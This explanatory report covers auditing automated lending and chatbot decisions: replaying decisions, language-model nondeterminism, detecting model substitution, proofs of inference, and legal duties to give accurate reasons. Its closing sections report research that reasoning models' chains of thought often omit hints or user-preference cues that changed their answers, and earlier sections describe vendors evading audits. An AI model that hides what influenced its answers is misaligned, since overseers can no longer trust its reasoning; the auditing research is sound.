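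The computer can flag hundreds of items. Under the amended AS 2301, the auditor must determine whether these items, individually or together, indicate errors in the accounts or weaknesses in the company's controls. The PCAOB allows auditors to investigate items in groups if they have something in common. In its example, exchange rate changes caused the differences between customer invoices and payments, and the company accounted for them correctly.

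Suppose the computer flags 140 of the lender's close refusals because the recorded review came after the notice. If 120 of them are from one day when the review system's clock ran two hours fast, the auditor can correct those times together. The other 20 have no common cause, so the auditor has to look at each one. Treating all 140 as clock errors would hide any real failures among the 20.

An auditor who checks every decision and finds no problems may still need more evidence. During the consultation, some commenters asked the PCAOB whether an analysis of a whole population that flagged nothing would be sufficient evidence. The PCAOB declined to say, because it depends on the circumstances. It gave the example of an analysis that matches every quantity invoiced with the quantity shipped. Both figures come from the company, so the auditor may also need to examine a sample of purchase orders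 and cash receipts, which come from outside. Similarly, an auditor who has matched all the lender's logged reasons with the notices may still need to compare a sample of files with the credit bureau's own reports.

If the auditor tests only specific items, the amendments also require the auditor to consider whether there is a reasonable possibility that the untested items contain a material error and, if so, to test for it. An auditor therefore can't ignore small transactions just because the largest ones were examined thoroughly.

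The most disputed amendment was paragraph .10A of AS 1105, on checking whether a company has altered electronic information that it received from outside. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, argued in its *Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date* (2025) that the paragraph was too unclear to implement. The PCAOB responded with its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025). The concern behind the paragraph is justified, because a computer can analyse 11,820 altered records as easily as genuine ones.

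### Searching for rare, severe failures

Some failures are so serious that even a very low rate is unacceptable. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day and gives dangerous medical advice in one out of 10,000, or about 100 times daily. A random sample of 299 conversations would miss every case about 97% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to read about 30,000 conversations.

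The auditor therefore has to search where such failures are likely. Complaints, conversations that staff have flagged and the limitations listed in the model card are good places to start. Suppose the chatbot's log for one week contains 100,000 conversations, 500 of which mention an overdose. The auditor reads all 500 and finds ten with dangerous advice. A random sample of 1,000 conversations from the log would have had only about a 10% chance of including at least one of those ten.

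The targeted search proves that the failure happens, but it doesn't measure how often it happens in the other 99,500 conversations. If the auditor also reads 500 of those at random and finds nothing wrong, there could still be up to about 600 dangerous answers among them, according to the formula. An auditor who reported "ten failures in 100,000 conversations" would be treating the unread conversations as safe.

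Auditors can also search for failures by giving the system new inputs that are likely to cause them. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that this can reveal rare failures, but that deliberately causing severe ones may be dangerous even in a test. For example, if an agent can transfer money, auditors should run such tests only with simulated transfers.

Jones and colleagues developed a way to estimate the risk of failures that a test hasn't produced. They calculated each request's probability p of producing the harmful output, which can be informative even if every output in the test was harmless. They converted p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). At the highest scores, the logarithm of the proportion of requests that score above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test set and extended it to predict how risky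 the riskiest request in a much larger set would be.

When one forecasting method used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across the sizes and models tested, it underestimated the risk of the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. These forecasts are too imprecise to show that a system meets a numerical limit, but they could give an auditor reason to keep looking after a test finds no problems. The auditor also needs enough access to the model to measure the probabilities of its responses, which logs of past conversations won't normally provide.

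The forecasts depend on the test requests resembling those the system receives in use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* warns that the forecasts can be inaccurate if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. For instance, if all the test conversations were in English, the highest scores might not reflect a failure that occurs only in Welsh. The auditor should compare the test set with the deployer's logs and add any missing languages, topics or types of user.

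## Running a recorded decision again

The auditor can test the record of each chosen case with a replay, by running the recorded version of the system on the recorded input and checking whether the output matches the recorded one.

### The procedure

For application 20417, which the lender refused with a score of 914, the auditor does the following:

1. Retrieve the version named in the record: scoring model 2.1 and data preparation code 5.3, with the settings in force on 3 March. The lender could give any file that name, so the auditor hashes the file and compares the result with a hash stored when the lender approved the version.
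2. Restore the data as they stood that day, using the stored form and the stored credit bureau report.
3. Run the software on a computer with no connection to the live systems, so that the replay can't send the applicant another notice.
4. Compare every stage, including the ratio of repayments to income, the probability of default, the score and the reasons. Two errors can cancel out in the final result.
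5. Explain every difference by changing one thing at a time until the recorded output reappears.

Suppose the replay gives a score of 929, which would have meant approval. The auditor sees that the replayed ratio is 30% instead of the recorded 42%, so the difference arose before the model ran. The lender has since changed a setting to prefer applicants' own figures, and the test computer used the new setting. With the old setting restored, the score is 914. If nobody could explain the difference, the lender could not show how it reached the score or the reasons, and the auditor would count the case as a deviation.

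A match shows that the record fits this model, but not that the refusal was lawful, because a discriminatory model would produce the same refusal in the replay. It also doesn't show when someone wrote the record. In August an employee could run version 2.1 on the stored application, copy the result into the log and date it 3 March, and the replay would still match. Only outside evidence, such as a Merkle root lodged in March, would expose this.

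The auditor should also run the version that the lender claims it didn't use. If the older version gives 902, the recorded 914 is good evidence that version 2.1 made the decision. If both versions give 914, the auditor can't tell from the score which one ran.

### Why language models are harder to replay

The lender's model applies a fixed calculation to a fixed set of figures, so a replay should give the same score, apart from rounding in the last decimal places. A replay also takes so little computing that the auditor can replay all 11,820 logged refusals.

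Setting a language model's temperature to zero removes random sampling, so the model always chooses the most probable token, or fragment of text, but it can still give different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports an experiment in which the model Qwen3-235B was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

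The underlying cause is rounding. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 when it adds from left to right, because each 4 is rounded away. If it adds the fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may change as a result.

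An AI system can give different answers to the same input, and Thinking Machines Lab showed that the main cause is the varying load on the server. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but the lab showed that repeating the same calculation gives identical results. To replay an answer exactly, an auditor would therefore need to know how busy the server was at the time, which an ordinary decision record doesn't contain.

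To fix this, the researchers rewrote the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the time to answer 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after the researchers improved one of the kernels.

Two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, now have modes based on this remedy. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's version. The remedy can greatly reduce a shared server's output. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a repeatable answer forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut output by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) proposes a different method, which pads batches to a repeatable shape so that the server can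 keep using most of its faster kernels.

These modes don't always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four deterministic set-ups of vLLM and SGLang by comparing, bit for bit, the scores a model calculates for every possible next token. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four set-ups matched in every comparison, but with Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every type of test. One test compared the scores from writing an answer token by token with those from reading the finished answer in a single pass, which an auditor could use to check a recorded answer quickly. Even with Llama, one SGLang set-up matched in only 3 of 384 of these comparisons.

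A mismatch in the last bit often leaves the text unchanged, so these results don't mean that the answers differed as often. Qin and colleagues also built their own engine, with a formal proof that it is deterministic, and it matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It was slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang, and the guarantee covers only a fixed model, software and hardware. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or type of graphics processors can also change a model's answers. An auditor told that a system is deterministic should run one case on both a quiet and a busy server before relying on that claim.

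Agents also depend on outside data. If an agent ordered a bureau report in March, the auditor should supply the stored report in the replay instead of letting the agent order a new one. If the replayed agent makes a request that the original agent never made, there is no stored response to give it, so the exact replay has to end there.

A vendor may also have withdrawn the recorded version of the model. Running its successor shows only how the successor behaves, so a lender that rents a model needs a contract under which the vendor keeps old versions available for as long as the lender keeps its records. The lender also needs to record the inputs to each decision. Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents out models, does not log requests by default, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

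### How probable was the recorded output?

When the output varies, the auditor can repeat the run many times and count how often the recorded output appears. Suppose the lender uses a language model to recommend "approve" or "refuse", and one record contains "refuse". The auditor runs the recorded input 200 times with the recorded model version and settings.

If 150 of 200 runs give "refuse", the record is plausible. The auditor has still found a problem, because about a quarter of identical applications would have received the opposite recommendation. If only four runs give "refuse", the recorded output had a probability of about 2%. This is a reason to look further, but a lender that makes thousands of decisions will get some improbable outputs even if its records are honest. If no run gives "refuse", the probability is below about 1.5% at 95% confidence, by the sampling formula for a clean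 sample.

Several records together give much stronger evidence than one. Suppose the auditor picks 40 records at random and finds that in each case the model gives its usual answer in 95% of runs. About two of the 40 records should then contain an unusual answer. If nine do, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about 1 in 8,000. The lender may have used another version of the model or another prompt, or someone may have altered the records.

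This method doesn't work for a whole letter, because the model will hardly ever write the same letter twice. The auditor can instead feed the recorded letter into the model and calculate how probable each token was. Any long text has a tiny overall probability, so the auditor needs to compare it with what is normal for the model. In *API-TAIL* (2026), the company TokenRhythm Technologies does this with the score

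z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprisal of token t (minus the logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the average surprisal the model would produce at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. If a letter's surprisals add up to 130, the expected total is 100 and the variances add up to 100, then z = (130 − 100)/10 = 3. Text that the model itself wrote would rarely score so high.

The auditor can do better if the record includes the random seed, the starting value from which the software derives its random numbers. Most current software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) recreates those random numbers and measures how far each recorded token's total fell below the highest. In the paper's tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens of output, the method almost perfectly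 distinguished the correct model from a copy compressed to 4-bit numbers.

Small changes were harder to detect. When honest runs of one larger model came from different types of chip, the basic score couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Without the seed, an auditor can use the average probability of the tokens, but this needs about five to ten times as much text to detect some faults. A dishonest provider can also defeat this check by adjusting the temperature.

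Karvonen and colleagues also warn about methods in which the provider stores a compressed copy of the model's internal calculations with each answer. A provider could write any text, run it through the correct model and store the resulting calculations, which would pass the check even though the model did not generate the text.

### Did the claimed model run?

If the lender rents its model, the auditor may have to rely on the vendor to run the replay, and the vendor may not be running the model it names. The vendor could save money by using a smaller model or a compressed copy instead.

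Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a statistical comparison of two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the service and one from a trusted copy of the model. The distance between the two sets is

E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the service, E means the average, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If both sets come from the same model, answers agree across the sets as often as within them, so the distance is about zero. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it detected a typical alteration about three-quarters of the time. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 each, and found that 11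 differed from the weights Meta had released. The test shows a difference but not its cause, which could be compression, a watermark or a software error.

A vendor can make substitution harder to detect by substituting only some answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that this test did no better than chance when 20% of answers came from a compressed copy. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style also failed to distinguish compressed copies from the originals. Asking the model for its name revealed at most its family and developer, and a hidden instruction could often change the answer. An auditor who treated every mismatch between answers as fraud would have accused all of the vendors, because at temperature zero none of the services' answers to 100 questions exactly matched those from a local copy.

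*API-TAIL* was designed to find partial substitution, and is much better at it. It counts the answers with z above 3, after adjusting for the service's apparent temperature. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with default settings, it never detected a 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights, which rules out most of the leading commercial models.

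Honest vendors can also fail such tests. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied services that sell coding agents, where vendors may legitimately change the system prompt or turn off the model's reasoning mode. Three of the six existing tests they tried rejected every audit of the right model when its reasoning was turned off. More data made the problem worse because the harmless difference became easier to detect. When the researchers compared their own measurements against only the default settings, the average false alarm rate for open-weight models rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as the audit grew fourfold.

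The solution is to make the permitted settings part of the claim. The auditor measures the genuine model under each permitted setting and rejects the claim only if no single setting explains all the evidence. This kept false accusations within the 5% limit in all 18 experimental settings, and it separated genuine models from substitutes far better than the existing tests did. An auditor of the lender should likewise get the vendor to list its permitted settings before testing, since otherwise the test could fail just because the vendor edited a prompt.

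Resold access carries a higher risk. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model offerings from three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares a service's answers with those of known models, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service but about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint that matches a different model as evidence of substitution, not proof, and they don't infer that the seller intended to deceive.

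All of these tests examine the service as it is now, so a pass in September doesn't establish which model answered in March. A vendor that recognises an audit could also send the auditor's requests to the genuine model. To test which model made a past decision, the auditor has to apply the probability checks to the recorded outputs.

### Proof that a model produced an output

A vendor can provide stronger evidence by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that can attest to which software and model it loaded. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced total output by less than 3% when a server handled 64 requests at once, and by about 15% when it handled one. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the vendor has to have been running the model on this hardware when the model made the decision.

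With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor does not need to trust the hardware. The vendor first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short code that fixes them without revealing them. The vendor then turns the model's calculation into a very large set of equations and produces a proof that the committed weights and the input lead to the output. The auditor can check the proof in seconds or less without seeing the weights.

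The difficulty is that the proof takes a lot of computation to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one system, zkLLM, takes about 13 minutes to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Part of the reason is that AI chips are built for fast, low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on every intermediate value. The fastest figure the paper lists is from a company called Attestable, whose system handles 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one H100 chip. noze notes that this system is limited to about 16,000 tokens of context and rounds part of the model's arithmetic to whole numbers. As of 12 August, Attestable hadn't named its proof method, which an auditor would need to know to judge how secure the proofs are.

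Checking only part of the calculation is much faster than proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the vendor commits to all the intermediate values in a Merkle tree, then reveals a few randomly chosen paths through the network. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by zkLLM. The proof was larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes. One check can miss a false calculation, so the method suits audits that check many answers.

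Xia and colleagues warn that a full proof would still be valid even if a vendor chose weights that made a large model do no more than a small one. The auditor needs to know that the committed weights belong to the model the vendor advertised to customers. Like a matching replay, a valid proof doesn't show that the input was true or the decision lawful.

For the lender's scoring model, an ordinary replay is simpler than a proof and is sufficient if the auditor can get the model file. Proofs are more useful when a vendor refuses to disclose its weights.

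### Changing one fact

Once a replay reproduces the recorded output, the auditor can change one fact in the input and run it again to see whether the outcome changes. The EU's Court of Justice has approved this kind of comparison as a way to explain an automated decision.

The replay of application 20417 with the wrong setting was, in effect, such a test. It replaced the bureau's disputed figure of 1,260 for monthly repayments with the applicant's 900, and the score rose from 914 to 929, which was enough to change the outcome. If the auditor instead removes only the missed payment, the score might rise to just 917, and the application would still be refused.

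The auditor should change the original data and let the software recalculate anything that depends on them. If the auditor reduced the repayments but left the stored ratio at 42%, the change might never reach the model. Some changes also create impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years of employment, and the model's output for them reveals little about real decisions. Changing two facts together can also alter a decision when changing either alone would not, so testing one change at a time may miss the cause.

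To test for discrimination, an auditor might run a decision again with the applicant's recorded sex changed. The result may stay the same because the model doesn't use that field, yet the model might still infer sex from a first name or an employment history. The auditor would have to change those details too, and it can be hard to decide which ones.

To test whether an applicant's name affects a language model's recommendation, the auditor has to run each version of the application many times, because the model can respond differently to the same input. Suppose the model recommends refusal in 60% of runs whatever the name. If the auditor ran the application once with each of two names, the recommendations would differ 48% of the time by chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Suppose instead that the auditor ran it 200 times with each name and got 120 refusals for one and 90 for the other, a difference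 of 15 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference typically varies by chance, is about 5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

When a person makes the final decision, rerunning the model with a changed input shows only how its recommendation would have changed. The reviewer of application 20417 saw a score of 914 and upheld the refusal. Rerunning the model cannot show what the same reviewer would have done with a score of 917.

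## Checking the reasons given for one decision

An auditor can find out what affected a decision by changing one fact and running it again. The organisation has usually already explained the decision in a refusal notice, a letter or the text a language model wrote before its answer. That explanation can be wrong even when the record is genuine and the decision was correct, so the auditor has to test it separately.

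### A refused €10 contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer identified in court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which rated her as not creditworthy enough. Her dispute with D&B led to the Court of Justice's judgment of 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

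CK first went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires. D&B challenged the order in court and argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her any more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company. D&B had sent CK a score and explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The court found that she couldn't tell from this how D&B had arrived at the score.

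The ruling became final, but CK still received nothing new. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that D&B had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court now had to work out exactly what D&B should hand over. It appointed an expert, who considered this the minimum:

- the personal data that D&B had processed to form the factors, such as date of birth, address and sex
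- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

With the intervals, CK could check her own values. If everyone aged 25 to 34 received the same value for age, for instance, she could see whether D&B had put her in the right band. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, all calculated by the same rule, so that she could verify the rest. A company could fairly easily invent a formula that fits one score, but fitting twelve months of scores would be much harder.

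The information D&B had sent CK, including the score, showed very good credit standing, but the assessment actually used was that she could not pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear indications that D&B's information was false, and it thought that only the expert's minimum would let anyone verify it. It reasoned that if people had no right to verify an explanation, any company could give them a false one. It referred the question to the Court of Justice.

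### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court ruled that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. It did not adopt the expert's list. CK has to be able to understand which of her data D&B used, however complex the system is. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result.

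The Court also dealt with the two conflicting assessments. D&B had to explain how it reached the one actually used. Any explanation of why it differed from the "equal weighting" result would also count as information about the logic involved. If D&B had never sent CK the profile the operator used, she could seek it under the ordinary right of access to her data. She could use the same right to check whether the data were correct.

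The Court held that a company that thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR precludes a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The national court still has to decide the dispute itself, according to the Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

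An auditor should therefore not cite the expert's list as a requirement of EU law. It is still a good evidence request, because an auditor needs the formula to check whether the explanation is true, even though the formula would be a poor explanation for an applicant such as CK. The words "actually applied" matter most here, because they mean that a record can show the explanation to be false.

The ruling covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The invented lender might argue that the ruling doesn't apply to the 2,400 refusals close to the cut-off, because a person reviewed them. The strength of that argument depends on the evidence that the reviews took place.

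### Specific reasons under US credit law

A US lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice that either gives the specific reasons or offers to provide them. Section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and the lender can't simply cite its internal standards or tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored".

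The lender must include a principal reason in the notice even if it seems odd, such as the age of the applicant's car. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, though it states that giving more than four is unlikely to help. Many notices also list the key factors that lowered a score bought from a credit bureau. That list doesn't satisfy the requirement, because it explains the bureau's score and not the lender's refusal.

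The reasons a lender must give depend on how it reached the decision. If it refused the application under a fixed rule against recent bankruptcies, the notice must give the bankruptcy as the reason. If the score didn't settle the matter and a person then refused the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the person's assessment.

The lender's scores of 910 to 919 look like such a band. The record of application 20417 contains two reasons calculated by the software but none from reviewer R17. The notice may be complete if R17 only confirmed the score, but it left out a reason if R17 was also worried by something in the bureau's report that the model doesn't score. An auditor can't tell which from the record, so the lender should have reviewers enter their reasons even when they agree with the model.

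The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to algorithms. Circular 2022-03 covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms. Circular 2023-03 covered the sample forms, and according to Guda and colleagues, lenders using AI could not rely on the forms' checklist unless the listed reasons matched the factors used. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents the CFPB withdrew that day during a review, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final.

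The duty to give accurate reasons comes from Regulation B itself, so this does not permit a lender to be less careful. The CFPB amended the regulation in 2026, with effect from 21 July. None of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns the reasons for a refusal, and Guda and colleagues confirm that the amendments did not change this requirement. An auditor should cite the regulation and its commentary, not the circulars.

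### A menu without the real reasons

On 10 July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest denied the allegations and settled without admitting them, so the allegations illustrate how the reasons given for a decision can be wrong but don't prove that Earnest gave wrong reasons.

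According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest employees who refused an application by hand chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models used information about education, including the applicant's degree type, the school's rank and the average default rate of its former students. Various versions of the menu omitted some of these factors. When the real reason was missing, the employee allegedly picked another one.

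Earnest also used a model to generate reasons. When it failed to produce a specific reason, an employee with no insight into the scoring model had to work out why that model had refused the application. Written policy required senior approval for exceptions to the models' recommendations, but until 2018 underwriters could in practice override the models on their own. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest had no practice for recording these decisions.

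Appendix C to Regulation B rules out picking the nearest available reason. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". An auditor can look for this fault before opening any file by comparing the model's inputs with the available reasons. An input that can lower the score but has no matching reason is a design fault. The auditor can then use the records to count how many refused applicants it affected.

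Under the settlement, Earnest must document every algorithmic lending decision and keep the documentation for four years after acting on the application. It must also maintain data for each applicant's account:

- the inputs
- the model's prediction
- how Earnest used the prediction
- whether it approved the application
- the price offered, if it approved the loan
- the loan's repayment problems, if the applicant accepted it

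The settlement doesn't give a separate period for keeping this second set of data. The list also omits the notice and its reasons, which an auditor would need for claim A. Another term partly makes up for this. It requires Earnest to have methods that let someone validate "each reason on every individual Adverse Action Notice", which is a stricter standard than showing that the reasons are usually right.

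### Why average importance misleads

Organisations often describe a model by ranking its inputs by average effect. This general description can be accurate and still give the wrong reason for a particular refusal.

Take a lender with a simpler model, which starts everyone at 620 points, adds or subtracts points for three factors, and refuses anyone below 600. On average, income moves a score by 30 points in one direction or the other, debt by 20 and account age by about 6. The model's documentation therefore ranks them in that order. One applicant's score looks like this:

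| Step | Points | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 620 |
| Income | +5 | 625 |
| Debt | −8 | 617 |
| Account age | −40 | 577 |

The applicant fell 23 points short of approval. She would have scored 585 and still been refused if she had lost no points for debt, but she would have scored 617 and received the loan if she had lost none for the age of her accounts. A notice based on the overall ranking of factors would list income first, even though her income raised her score. She might then spend a year trying to earn more, when the obstacle was that her accounts were new.

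The average for account age is low because few applicants are in her position. If account age moves 95% of scores by 4 points and the other 5% by 40, the average is 5.8 (0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 40). So the ranking is least useful for people with unusual files, who may most need an accurate reason.

### Dividing one score among its inputs

Feature attribution divides one output among the inputs that produced it. In the example above, the points already do this because the model only adds them up. In many models, however, the effect of one input depends on the others.

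Suppose a different model starts at 620 and takes off 30 points only if the applicant has both high debts and new accounts. An applicant with both scores 590 and is refused at a cut-off of 600. Three reasonable methods divide the 30 lost points differently:

| Method | Debt | Account age |
|---|---|---|
| Start from this applicant and correct one factor at a time | 30 | 30 |
| Start from an applicant with neither problem and add one at a time | 0 | 0 |
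| Shapley value | 15 | 15 |

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. The software switches the inputs one by one from typical values to the applicant's, and notes how much the score changes at each switch. It then averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [f(S with i) − f(S)]

Here f is the model's score, S is the set of inputs switched before input i, and φᵢ is the share given to i. If debt is switched first, the score doesn't change, and switching account age then lowers it by all 30 points. In the other order, switching debt lowers the score by all 30, so each factor's average is 15. The shares always add up to the difference between the typical score and the applicant's, which isn't true of either of the other methods in this example.

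Thirty inputs can form more than a billion sets, so software usually has to estimate the values for a complex model. If it estimates them by random sampling, two runs can rank factors with similar values differently. The lender should record the sampling seed or use enough samples to make the ranking stable.

The choice of typical values matters too. The CFPB's commentary accepts a comparison with the average points of applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off, or with the average points of all applicants. The same refusal can then have different main reasons:

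| Factor | This applicant | Average near the cut-off | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 30 | 38 | 8 | 55 | 25 |
| Account age | 20 | 35 | 15 | 40 | 20 |

If the notice had room for only one reason, the first comparison would give account age and the second would give debt. Under the commentary, the lender may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to either. Claim A, that each notice gives the main reasons actually used, is therefore too vague to test until the lender states its method. The ICO's *Documentation*, UK guidance on explaining AI decisions, suggests that organisations document the tools they use to produce explanations and the explanation of the actual outcome. With both records, the auditor can recalculate the reasons and compare them with the notice.

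### Making reasons look fair

Because the methods can give different reasons for the same refusal, a lender can influence which reasons it reports without changing any decisions. It could calculate both of the CFPB's comparisons for every refusal and report whichever reason was less embarrassing. Each notice might look defensible on its own, so the auditor should check that the lender chose one method in advance and used it for every refusal.

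A lender can also hide a large factor by splitting it up. In the 577-point case, suppose the model used eight related figures for account age, such as the age of the oldest account, the age of the newest and the average age, and each took off 5 points. Debt, which took off 8 points, would be listed as the first reason, although account age took off 40 in total. The auditor can add up the points for inputs that describe the same thing before ranking the reasons.

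Attribution can also hide discrimination. If the model never receives the applicant's sex, attribution gives sex a share of zero, even if the model infers it from shopping history. An auditor needs results broken down by sex to detect this.

Deliberate deception is harder to find. Software often calculates attributions by running the model on artificial applicants, made, for example, by combining one person's income with another's debts. Many of these look unlike any real application. A dishonest lender could program its system to recognise them and send them to a harmless model, while a discriminatory model scored the real applicants. The attributions would then accurately describe the harmless model, which played no part in decisions about real applicants.

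Some explanation software can also give the wrong reasons, without any dishonesty, because it trains a simpler model to imitate the real one and takes the reasons from the imitation. Even if the two models agree on 97% of decisions, they may rely on different inputs. To guard against both problems, the auditor can make small, realistic changes to recorded applications and run them through the model version named in the record.

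### What a language model's reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can omit factors that influenced the answer, but it reads like a list of reasons, and an organisation might copy it into a notice.

Researchers usually test the reasons a model gives by planting a hint. They ask a question with and without the hint, pick out the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions, using hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

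The model acknowledged some types of hint in its reasoning much more often than others. It did so 35.5% of the time when the hint was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, and 79.4% of the time when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. In 2025 Chen and colleagues had reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while Young reported 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. An auditor cannot reliably apply any one of these figures to a lender's system, but there was a substantial share of omissions in all of these measurements.

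The models mentioned the hint less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. By a rough keyword count, they mentioned it in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the answer in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found a similar pattern in 10,506 cases, with the hint mentioned only in the reasoning in 55.4% and in neither place in 11.8%. A short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so the gap alone doesn't show concealment, though Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. Even so, a lender that stores only the answer may lose the best written evidence of what influenced it.

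The information that influences an agent often comes from a tool, such as an email search, rather than from the user. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's preference, for example a political one, and checked whether each model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to that preference. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it arrived either in the user's message or through a tool.

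All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came through a tool, even though the wording was identical. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points to 77. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The most important quantity for an auditor is how often the answer follows the preference with no record of the decision:

unrecorded = followed × (1 − recorded)

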